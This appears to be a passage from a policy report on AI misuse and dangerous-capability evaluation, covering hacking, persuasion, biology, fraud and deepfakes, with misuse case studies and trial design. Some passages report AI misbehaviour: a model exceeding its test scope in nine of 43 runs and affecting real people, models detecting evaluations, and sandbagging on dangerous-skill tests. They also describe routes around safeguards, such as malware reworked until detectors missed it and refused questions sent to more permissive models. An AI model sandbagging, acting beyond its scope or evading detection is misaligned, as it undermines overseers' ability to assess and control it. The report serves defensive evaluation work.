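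### The dates so far

The table below gives the earliest good evidence for each domain, with a judgement of its strength in brackets. The last two rows cover harms that are not text-native.

| Domain | Expert-level test result | Controlled effect on people or real systems | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | May 2026: a model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours (strong, but without defenders) | July 2026: a model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a real design not yet in use (strong) | November 2025: Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign (strong on harm, moderate on AI's share of the work) |
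| Persuasion | From October 2025: AI out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversation (strong) | 2024: talking to a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories (strong) | Empty: influence operations exist, but none has a measured effect on opinion |
| Biological protocol design | Mid-2024: a model beat experts at written troubleshooting (moderate) | Mid-2025 models: no clear gain for novices in the laboratory trial (moderate, because few people finished) | Empty |
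| Fraud by conversation | Empty: no comparison with experienced scammers | 2025: an AI agent won more trust than a human in the romance-baiting study (weak, with 22 people) | Late 2024: scam workers described using ChatGPT daily (strong on use, weak on added harm) |
| Market manipulation | Empty for language models | Empty outside simulations | Empty |
| Sexual deepfakes | No expert standard applies | Not needed, since making the image is already a harm | Late 2017: face-swapped pornography spread online (strong) |
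| Fraud by cloned voice or video | No expert standard applies | 2025: listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time (moderate) | 2019: a British energy firm lost money to a caller with its parent company's chief executive's voice (moderate) |

Models reached expert-level results on text skills in an unexpected order. Biological troubleshooting came first, although making an organism also takes hands and materials, followed by persuasion and then hacking. All three skills need only text, so the interface can't explain the gap of almost two years between the first and the last. Task length is a better explanation. A troubleshooting question needs one answer and the debates lasted minutes, whereas the network attack would take an expert many hours. The skills may also have arrived earlier than these dates, since a model may have been able to out-persuade debaters before anyone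 arranged the contest.

The documented-harm column fits the hypothesis better. Hacking and conversational fraud have had victims, while biological protocol design has none on record more than two years after a model first beat experts on a written test. In hacking, harm occurred about six months before a model completed the simulated network alone, because people supplied what the model lacked. Test dates are therefore a poor guide to when harm occurs.

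The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories shows that an effect measured under controlled conditions can be very different from a harm. Bengio and colleagues report that belief fell by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 participants, and that the effect was still present two months later. This is good evidence that a model can change firmly held beliefs, but the participants had agreed to the conversation, and the change was arguably good for them.

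Bengio and colleagues also assessed how far AI had contributed to trends in attacks between 2024 and 2025. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and had likely contributed to influence operations. They thought its role in the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes. So AI was helping criminals deceive people before it clearly helped them break into computers. When their report came out in February 2026, they knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but the Hugging Face incident that July made this out of date.

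### Why fake images and voices came early

The earliest harms in the table needed images or sound. By late 2017, users of the website Reddit were sharing pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. In 2019 fraudsters took about €220,000 from the British energy firm, which believed it was following its parent company's orders. The firm's insurer provided the evidence that software had generated the voice giving those orders. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

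Sexual deepfakes have also affected many more people than these cases suggest. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. In Britain, 15% of adults reported seeing pornographic deepfakes. The vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. For fraud, Bengio and colleagues found no systematic data on how often criminals use cloned voices or how much victims lose.

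These cases contradict the predicted order if the hypothesis is about AI in general. They happened early because each plan had only one hard step, and a specialised model could do it. Somebody who wants to make a sexual deepfake can usually find photographs of the victim online and has somewhere to post the result. Making the fake was the only step that used to require skill. Fraudsters who impersonated executives already had a story to tell and an account to receive the money, but they could not imitate the executives' voices.

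Removing a single obstacle can greatly increase a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan depends on imitating someone's voice, and everything else in it has a 50% chance of working. If a human mimic would fool the victim 1% of the time, the plan works in 1 of 200 attempts. If a voice clone would fool the victim 80% of the time, the plan works in 80 of 200.

The fakes also did not need to be very good. A cloned voice has to convince one person for a few minutes, and a sexual deepfake can do harm even when everyone knows that it is synthetic, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The standard is higher for an intruder, whose commands have to work.

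Abundant training data probably helped too. Photographs and recordings of speech were as easy to collect in bulk as text, which fits the explanation that AI first learns whatever people have recorded most.

One could defend the hypothesis by limiting it to language models, since the early deepfakes came from other kinds of software. That is a fair reading of the original argument, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for planning defences. A fake does the same harm whichever kind of model made it, and a language model can now call an image or voice generator as a tool. Anyone breaking a threat into steps should therefore ask whether another program, as well as a person or a paid service, could do the steps that need more than text.

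### Evidence from the misuse of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is useful here because it covers hacking, propaganda, fraud and biology during the same months. The cases are the most notable and novel Anthropic found, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

Hacking had the clearest victims. A French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up a movement's supporters by name. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage group had AI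 agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

People still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to profit from it. Most of the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. Anthropic argues that these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of the company's investigators, who had no group of similar attackers without AI for comparison.

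The propaganda cases were far less successful. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. It also ran more than 250 fake accounts to promote them, but few real readers responded. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters had about a thousand fake accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread to communities of real users.

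The operations that reached the most real people used state media. One broadcast pro-Russian material daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. This fits the label "access" for the step of reaching people. Text that is easy to produce doesn't automatically find readers, although GPT-2's release was staged out of fear that such text would flood public debate.

Fraud fell between the two. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy coins in the app to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for live video calls, and there was about one real profile for every three artificial ones.

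The hired workers overcame the one obstacle that text alone could not, as a volunteer did for the agents' party in San Francisco. The case goes further than the romance-baiting study because the conversations ran without a human operator and the users were paying customers. But Anthropic does not report how much the users lost. In a few of the exchanges it sampled, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

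None of the five biology cases belongs in the table's empty cell. All five involved working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's ban on use in their countries.

- One group sought help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the platform that the group used later sent refused questions to more permissive models.
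- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help.
- A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
- A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing related molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
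- Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. Its head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

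Outside experts were at least as cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was related to a weapons programme. Judging that would require the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence about the country. The secrecy could be a warning sign, but it could also mean that ordinary scientists wanted the best available tools.

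In these cases, the people using Claude for sensitive biology were scientists with institutional backing and, in at least two cases, apparent access to laboratories or virus samples. Claude helped them with writing, planning and analysis. These scientists resemble trained biologists, a group the laboratory trial did not study.

Anthropic also found serious misuse outside the four domains. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Most of that work was software engineering, and the state could supply the access to phone networks that an ordinary criminal would lack. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to make surveillance cheaper, and this early harm fits the text hypothesis well. In Yemen, a group that already had the hardware used Claude to write guidance software for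 a rocket. Its test flight appears to have failed, so the code was apparently not enough to make the weapon work.

### Which harms leave a record

The record includes only harms that somebody could notice. AI companies can observe only the misuse of their own models. Anthropic may find an influence operation while the people behind it are still writing the material, but it has to rely on outside research once the campaign is live. Mali's surveillance system used local models once it was running, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it.

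Hacking is comparatively easy to document because computers keep logs, stolen files turn up for sale, and an extortionist has to contact the victim. Fraud victims know their money has gone, but they may be too embarrassed to report it and may never learn that a machine wrote the messages. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after talking to it for five minutes. A cloned voice is easier to recognise afterwards, because the real person can say they never made the call. The record may therefore exaggerate voice fraud relative to text fraud. That bias can't explain why deepfakes came first, because criminals had no capable language model to use in 2017.

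Successful covert persuasion might leave no trace, because people rarely know what changed their minds. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, but classifiers and readers would be most likely to miss AI text that is convincing. Anthropic rates influence operations on a six-category scale that measures how far their content spreads, so an operation that changed the minds of a few hundred important people in private conversations would get a low rating.

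Poor detection can also change the apparent order of harms. Suppose that one successful hack and one successful persuasion campaign happen every month, and that investigators discover half of the hacks but only one in 20 of the campaigns. On average, they would discover the first hack after two months and the first persuasion campaign after 20. By December 2026, only 13 months had passed since Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. The cell for persuasion could therefore be empty because successful campaigns went undetected, although the weak effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week experiment suggests that large successes are rare.

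Public databases have a different problem, because they depend on what the press covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor in which reports involving generated content have risen sharply since 2021. One entry, *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), summarises an article in which experts warn about scams in general. The entry describes the losses mentioned in the article as direct harm from AI, without identifying a particular case. More articles about scams can therefore raise the count even if the number of scams stays the same.

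The lack of recorded harm in biology is stronger evidence about individuals than about states. A large attack by an individual would probably attract attention, though investigators could mistake the release of a virus that already circulates for a natural outbreak. A state could use a model in a secret weapons programme for years without causing visible harm. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence about states' use of AI in this field is often classified, and that treaties and security laws limit what researchers can test or publish.

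## Choosing evaluations that match the interface

Tests can give earlier warning than records of harm, but a test that uses the wrong interface can mislead. A written exam can show a garage what job applicants know about engines, but not whether they can free a rusted bolt.

### Matching the test to the step

The labels an analyst gives to the steps of a threat largely determine which tests to run. The bottleneck step is a sensible place to start.

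| What the step needs | Suitable test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with the model working alone | Questions, then an agent in a simulated system | Whether the model can do the step |
| Text, with a person using the model | A trial of people with and without the model | How much better the person does |
| Screen, sight or sound | The same tests with real screens, photographs or speech | Whether the model copes without a written description |
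| Hands and materials | A trial in which people do the physical work | Whether advice leads to a finished product |
| Access | Field data, or an attempt to get past the safeguard | How often a bank, platform or supplier lets the attempt through |

Question-and-answer tests take the fewest resources to run and can show early on that a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Tests that have the model act as an agent in a simulated system also require it to find the problem for itself. AISI uses both kinds of test, along with longer written tasks, uplift studies and attempts by experts to defeat safeguards.

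Testers sometimes use an agent test when they need a trial with people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses capture-the-flag problems, in which the player must retrieve a protected piece of data, to measure how much AI helps human attackers. But AI agents solved the problems alone, so the scores are evidence of what AI can do autonomously rather than how much it helps people.

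*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that did include people. Participants with a little scientific training planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group had the model from the start, and another had only public tools such as a search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second.

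Comparing people who planned with and without the model on the first day shows how much the model helps someone start from nothing. The third group was meant to show how much the model improves an existing plan, but some of that improvement could have come from having a second day to work. People usually improve a plan when they get an extra day, and no group revised its plans without the model.

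Gupta and colleagues also decided in advance who counted as a non-expert and what counted as a material gain. Some plans written with the model's help contained instructions that graders rated as highly as an expert's, yet the study confirmed a material gain in only one of the four domains. A good answer therefore doesn't establish uplift, because people may do nearly as well with a search engine. The trial ended with a written plan, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried the plan out.

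Access steps need different evidence, because a written test cannot show whether a bank will freeze an account. Platforms and banks have records of attempts they blocked and some they missed, and testers can attack a safeguard under controlled conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent can evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A version of the model without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. This raises concern about the software, but it does not measure how often an order would go through, since a supplier can also check who the customer is.

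### What a text-only test can rule out

A plan that needs a certain text step can't succeed more often than that step does, so testing the step puts a ceiling on the plan's success rate. Suppose novices using a model write a workable protocol 3% of the time. Then at most 3% of their attempts can succeed, however skilled they are at the physical work. If they write one 95% of the time, the ceiling is 95%, which is hardly informative because the plan would still succeed less than 1% of the time if they could do the physical work in only one attempt out of a hundred.

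If a model fails at a text step that a plan requires, that is evidence against its usefulness for the whole plan, but only if the actor has no other way to complete the step. A trained biologist who can write the protocol unaided may still benefit from a model that can't, because it could help with something else. When the main obstacle is a physical step, success on the text step is only weak evidence that the model would be useful for the plan.

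Testers must also break the work into steps as small as those an attacker would use. A model that could not complete a whole intrusion on its own might still have provided the help that the state group got in the 2025 espionage campaign.

The number of test runs matters too. AISI usually repeats each task ten times. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures the limit falls to about 3%, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need many more runs when attempts are quick, as in hacking, than when each attempt takes months.

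A negative result also applies only to the kind of actor the test imitates. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two pandemic science experts used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist, and found the model weak at coming up with new threats. This is some reassurance about non-specialists, but much less about specialists, who could suggest ideas and ask the model to develop them.

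### Getting a model's best performance

A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, a practice researchers call elicitation. AISI found that in late 2024, the best software built around a model increased the average success rate on a standard set of programming tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. New models in the basic set-up did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. A tester who uses only basic software may therefore underestimate a model by a generation, although AISI's later results suggested that the difference between basic and best software was shrinking.

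A small token budget has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 reliably solved the last of AISI's hardest short cyber tasks only after AISI lifted the token cap. Testers can check for this by running the same tasks with several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's limit.

Refusals can also look like inability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and correctly answers 36 of the other 60. Its raw score is 36%, and its score on the questions it answered is 60%. If it had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 36% to 76%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which is better than counting them as wrong but can still mislead if models mostly refuse the hardest questions.

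A better method is to test a version that does not refuse. Sonnet refused to design manipulative orders in *TradeGauntlet*, which does not show whether it could have. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards, which separates what the model can do from what the public can get it to do. The tests also revealed a fault in an early version, which refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

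### How many people an uplift trial needs

Suppose that 6% of novices finish a laboratory project with only the internet, close to the rate in the Active Site trial, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 12% with a model. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model makes no difference, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

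n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.06, p₂ is 0.12 and p̄ is their average, 0.09. The number 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The first term in the square brackets is 0.793 and the second is 0.338. The square of their sum is about 1.28, and dividing that by 0.06², or 0.0036, gives 356 people per group.

That is 712 people in total, compared with 153 in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. Far fewer people finished, and the researchers later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

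Some researchers recommend stricter standards, which require even larger trials.

| Standard | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 356 |
| 5% level, 95% power | 589 |
| 0.5% level, 80% power | 605 |
| 0.5% level, 95% power | 899 |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, to avoid reporting false effects. The 95% power standard seems better suited to deciding whether to keep a safeguard, since a false alarm there mainly causes inconvenience.

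Few organisations could run laboratory trials this large. At the Active Site trial's 156 hours per person, 712 participants would spend about 111,000 hours in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that staff also have to watch participants directly, to collect data and for safety, and concludes that the cost puts a hard limit on how often anyone can measure uplift this way.

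Smaller trials can still be informative if they measure intermediate steps, because differences are easier to detect when success is neither very rare nor almost certain. Going from 6% to 12% slightly more than doubles the odds of success. On a step that 40% of people complete unaided, the same proportional increase in odds would raise completion to about 59%, and a trial could detect it with 108 people per group.

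Researchers should choose these steps before the trial, or they may report only the ones that improved. They should also count everyone assigned to each group, including people who never reach the later steps. If a model helps weaker participants get through the first step, the people who reach the second step with the model will be less skilled on average than those who reach it without the model. Comparing only those people could make a useful model look harmful.

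At least some of the steps should come early. Hong and colleagues chose one milestone for each task in advance, but most of these milestones came too late to distinguish people who had made good progress from those who had barely started, so they had to add a more detailed analysis. A clear gain on early steps does not guarantee more finished projects, since a model may help people start a task and then give them bad advice about a later part.

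Trials of written work can use fewer people because each person can complete many tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with 57 novices, only ten of whom did the multiple-choice and short written tasks. But some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so the average beginner might have gained less.

### How tests go wrong

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, became saturated almost as soon as it was ready. Two models solved it, so AISI could compare them by time and cost but not by whether they succeeded.

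Testers can then write harder problems or use real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks that used them. This kind of test has no maximum score, but it is hard to repeat exactly because a flaw is no longer unknown once found.

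Results can also be out of date by the time they appear. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Adding models during a trial keeps it current but makes it harder to tell which model had an effect, so *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version. Researchers could then save the questions participants asked and ask each new model the same ones, which would at least update the written part of the result.

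Written tests are much faster. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Only tests this quick can influence a launch, so developers will probably keep relying on written tests even for threats where physical work matters more.

Testers may also withhold images or tools that a real attacker would have. They should run some tasks both with and without these, because a jump in the score when they are restored is the clearest sign that the restricted test understated the model's capability. Withholding tools can still be sensible. AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests because attackers have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended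 scope in nine of 43 runs of one such test, affecting real people and organisations.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes make the tests safer, but a model might now fail a task it could complete with an attacker's unrestricted connection. CSIS accepts that safe tests can't fully reproduce real conditions, and recommends that testers disclose the limits along with the score.

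Finally, a model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Anthropic's own audits, such awareness appeared to shape a choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offered little evidence of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

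A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower when told that high scores would bring restrictions. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but by late 2025 it had not seen them do so spontaneously. Testers can look for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks with and without a reason to fail. If a model misses easy problems but solves harder ones of the same kind, that is also a reason to investigate.

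Disguising a test helps only if the testers know what gives it away. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* distinguishes between models that have memorized a published test and models that infer from context that someone is testing a particular skill. Writing new questions solves the first problem, but solving the second requires a more realistic setting.

A model can fail an evaluation on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, but it can't break into a network without the ability to do so. Sandbagging therefore mainly weakens the argument that a threat is ruled out because the model failed a text step. A developer who relies on that argument needs evidence that the model was trying.

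### What developers and institutes test now

Hacking and biology receive the most attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It does not track persuasion or financial manipulation. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November 2026 card for its 5.2 models covers biology and cybersecurity and has a section on malicious influence campaigns. AISI tests cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and studies persuasion as part of its work on AI's effects on society.

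| Domain | Tests in use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Short problems, simulated networks, searches for flaws in real software | Skilled defenders who respond, and uplift to human attackers |
| Biological protocol design | Written questions, computer-based agent tasks, simulated laboratory work | Physical trials with current models, especially with trained biologists |
| Persuasion | Typed conversations, and models trying to persuade other models | Speech, and audiences that nobody has paid to listen |
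| Financial manipulation and fraud | Academic market simulations, a small romance-scam experiment, one scenario about agents that collude to deceive | Regular tests of new models |

Biology has many tests, but most cover written or computer-based steps. A developer could add ten more question sets without learning whether a novice can keep cells alive.

Evaluations cover financial manipulation and fraud the least. Neither OpenAI's tracked categories nor AISI's list of test domains includes it by name. The closest item in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is a scenario in which several agents use impersonation and other deception to obtain money or sensitive information. The February 2026 update revised the cyber and persuasion tests but not that scenario. Developers probably give fraud less attention because their frameworks focus on catastrophes, and each case of fraud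 usually harms only a few people.

Better tests could match each step's label, text or access. For the text steps, researchers could have a model that does not refuse and experienced fraud investigators each play the scammer, then compare the results. They could also give trading agents a dishonest customer in a simulated market. For the access steps, banks and brokers could check whether their controls stop agents that use test accounts.

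### When to test again

CSIS recommends testing models regularly and reassessing them after any material change in performance. A new interface should also prompt a retest, because it can change a step's label even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

| Event | What may change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model can hold a spoken conversation | Steps that required a human caller | Persuasion and impersonation by voice |
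| The model gets better at interpreting images or video | Steps that required somebody to look | Troubleshooting from a beginner's own pictures |
| The model can operate ordinary programs and websites | Steps that had no text route | Whole tasks, including the website checks meant to stop bots |
| An automated laboratory accepts a model's orders | Steps that required skilled hands | Simulated laboratory work and the laboratory's checks on orders |
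| A bank, broker or platform admits agents | Steps that required a person's account | Spending limits, identity checks and surveillance |
| A developer trains a model for one field | The difficulty of text steps in that field | Questions and agent tasks in the field |
| Better software or lower prices | The number and length of attempts | Earlier failures, with a larger budget |
| A developer weakens a safeguard or releases a model's weights | Who can use the model's full abilities | Uplift for actors whom the safeguard used to stop |

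OpenAI has reassessed risks after several such changes. In July 2025 it released an agent that combined a visual browser with a terminal. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* reported results from eight biological and chemical tests of a model specialised for the life sciences.

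Laboratory access is harder to assess. The GPT-6.2 card describes a simulation in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over what would be weeks of work. Turner quotes OpenAI admitting that it does not yet know what score would indicate a concerning level of uplift. Developers should choose that threshold before they see their model's score, because afterwards they will be tempted to set it just above that score.

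Some of these events happen outside AI companies. A contract laboratory might start accepting orders through an API, or a broker might let agents open accounts, without telling any AI developer. Somebody therefore has to monitor these services as well as new models. A government institute is probably better placed to do this than a company that tests only its own products.

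## Setting priorities among the threats

Which threat to work on first depends on how soon each could arrive, how long a defence takes to build, how much damage the threat could do, how many people could carry it out and whether the damage is reversible. The threat that arrives first is therefore not always the first priority.

### How late a defence can start

Suppose that threat A will arrive in 6 months and its defence takes 3 months to build, while threat B will arrive in 30 months and its defence takes 48. The latest time to start building a defence is the threat's arrival time minus the building time. Work on A's defence can therefore wait three months, but work on B's should have started 18 months ago and is already late, even though A will arrive first.

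If different people would build the two defences, as virologists and network engineers would, B's team should start today and A's within three months. If one team has to build both, starting with A would finish A's defence in month 3 and B's in month 51, leaving everyone exposed to B for 21 months. Starting with B would still leave everyone exposed to B for 18 months, and A's defence would not be ready until 45 months after A arrives. Starting with A therefore adds 3 months of exposure to B and avoids 45 months of exposure to A. The team should start with B only if a month of exposure to B does more than 15 times as much harm as a month of exposure to A.

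Other dates can change the answer for a single team.

| What changes | Undefended months if the team starts with A | Undefended months if the team starts with B | How many times costlier a month of B must be for B to go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 0, B 21 | A 45, B 18 | 15 |
| B arrives in 12 months | A 0, B 39 | A 45, B 36 | 15 |
| B arrives in 60 months | A 0, B 0 | A 45, B 0 | A always goes first |
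| A arrives in 36 months | A 0, B 21 | A 15, B 18 | 5 |
| A's defence takes 12 months | A 6, B 30 | A 54, B 18 | 4 |

If B arrives earlier, the situation is worse, but the order of priorities stays the same because B's defence would be late either way. The case for working on B's defence first is stronger if A arrives later, or if A's defence takes so long that it delays work on B's.

Forecasters can rarely give a single date. Suppose B is equally likely to arrive in 12, 30 or 60 months, and a defence started today would be ready in 48. People would be exposed for 36 months, 18 months or not at all, an average of 18 months. This is longer than the 14-month gap between B's average arrival date and the completion of the defence, because finishing early in one case doesn't shorten the exposure in the others. Waiting a year for a better forecast would raise the average exposure to 26 months,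 so it makes sense only if the forecast might show that the defence is unnecessary or of the wrong kind.

A developer can also postpone a threat by holding back a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to build better protections, and that its chief executive said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. In the example, a six-week delay would increase the time to spare on A from 3 months to 4.5, but B's defence would still be 16.5 months late. Delays of this length help with defences that take weeks, but only if no other developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

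Defences that take a long time to build have to be started on the basis of a forecast, before any model has the dangerous capability. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the American Congress, argues that such forecasts were possible for hacking. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score on a programming benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93% that spring. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

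Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and those companies have an interest in seeming predictable. AISI found that Mythos Preview was well above the trend AISI had estimated for cyber skills. But even with an imperfect trend, defenders would have had more than a year's notice.

### Damage, actors and reversibility

A rough way to compare undefended months is to multiply attempts per month by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. If people attempt A 1,000 times a month, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a month. If somebody attempts B once every 100 months, also with a 1% chance of success, and a success costs $1 trillion, the expected damage is $100 million a month.

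B is then ten times as costly as A, which is less than 15, so a single team should still start with A. If a success cost $2 trillion, the team should start with B. Nobody can estimate the cost of such a rare event to within a factor of two, so the calculation can't settle a close case. It is more useful for showing which guess the decision depends on.

If a model lets ten times as many people attempt B, and each is as likely to try and to succeed as before, the expected damage rises tenfold. Reversibility is harder to include because the calculation counts every undefended month equally. Banks learn from early frauds, so their losses may fall in later months, but an epidemic can keep spreading after the person who started it has stopped. Defenders can't rely on learning from the first successful attack if its harm could be irreversible.

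The table below gives rough judgements for the four domains.

| Domain | Capable actors | Can anyone undo the damage? | Defences that take weeks or months | Defences that take years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Many, and more with each open model | Backups restore files but do not make stolen data secret again | Installing repairs, closing accounts | Replacing old software and equipment |
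| Persuasion | Few have an audience or the money to buy one | Opinions drift back, but an election result stands | Removing fake accounts | New identity rules for platforms |
| Biology | Few, and mostly trained | No | Filters on models | New vaccines, screening by every DNA supplier |
| Fraud and market manipulation | Many fraudsters, fewer manipulators | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the money in time | Order limits, delays on large payments | Surveillance that covers many banks and brokers |

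Every domain has both quick and slow defences, so ranking individual defences makes more sense than ranking whole domains. A government that puts cyber first and biology last might spend its next million on a minor cyber project while delaying a vaccine programme that needs a four-year head start.

### Present harm or the worst case

There is a strong case for putting cyber defence first because attacks are already increasing. Meserole's testimony supports this, though it was for a hearing on cybersecurity and does not compare hacking with other threats. Small operators in water, energy, health care and local government often have weak defences. Skilled attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort, but that is likely to change as AI agents do more of the work. Because the threat is already present, defenders can also see within weeks whether a measure reduces successful attacks.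 The danger is that the urgent work never runs out, so nobody starts the slower work of defending against other threats.

Others give priority to the worst case, which puts biological weapons first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for hacking. One threshold covers new weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise warns that a new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards available.

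Another argument for prioritising biological threats is that they are hard to defend against. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason to protect models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to help against hacking. Karnofsky applies a similar test when choosing which capabilities deserve costly commitments in advance. If quick, cheap measures can control a danger, developers can adopt them as soon as the danger seems plausible.

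Jia and colleagues add that relying on attackers' inexperience would be unwise, partly because many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. Novices did poorly in the Active Site trial, which is evidence against this view, although the models in that trial are now old.

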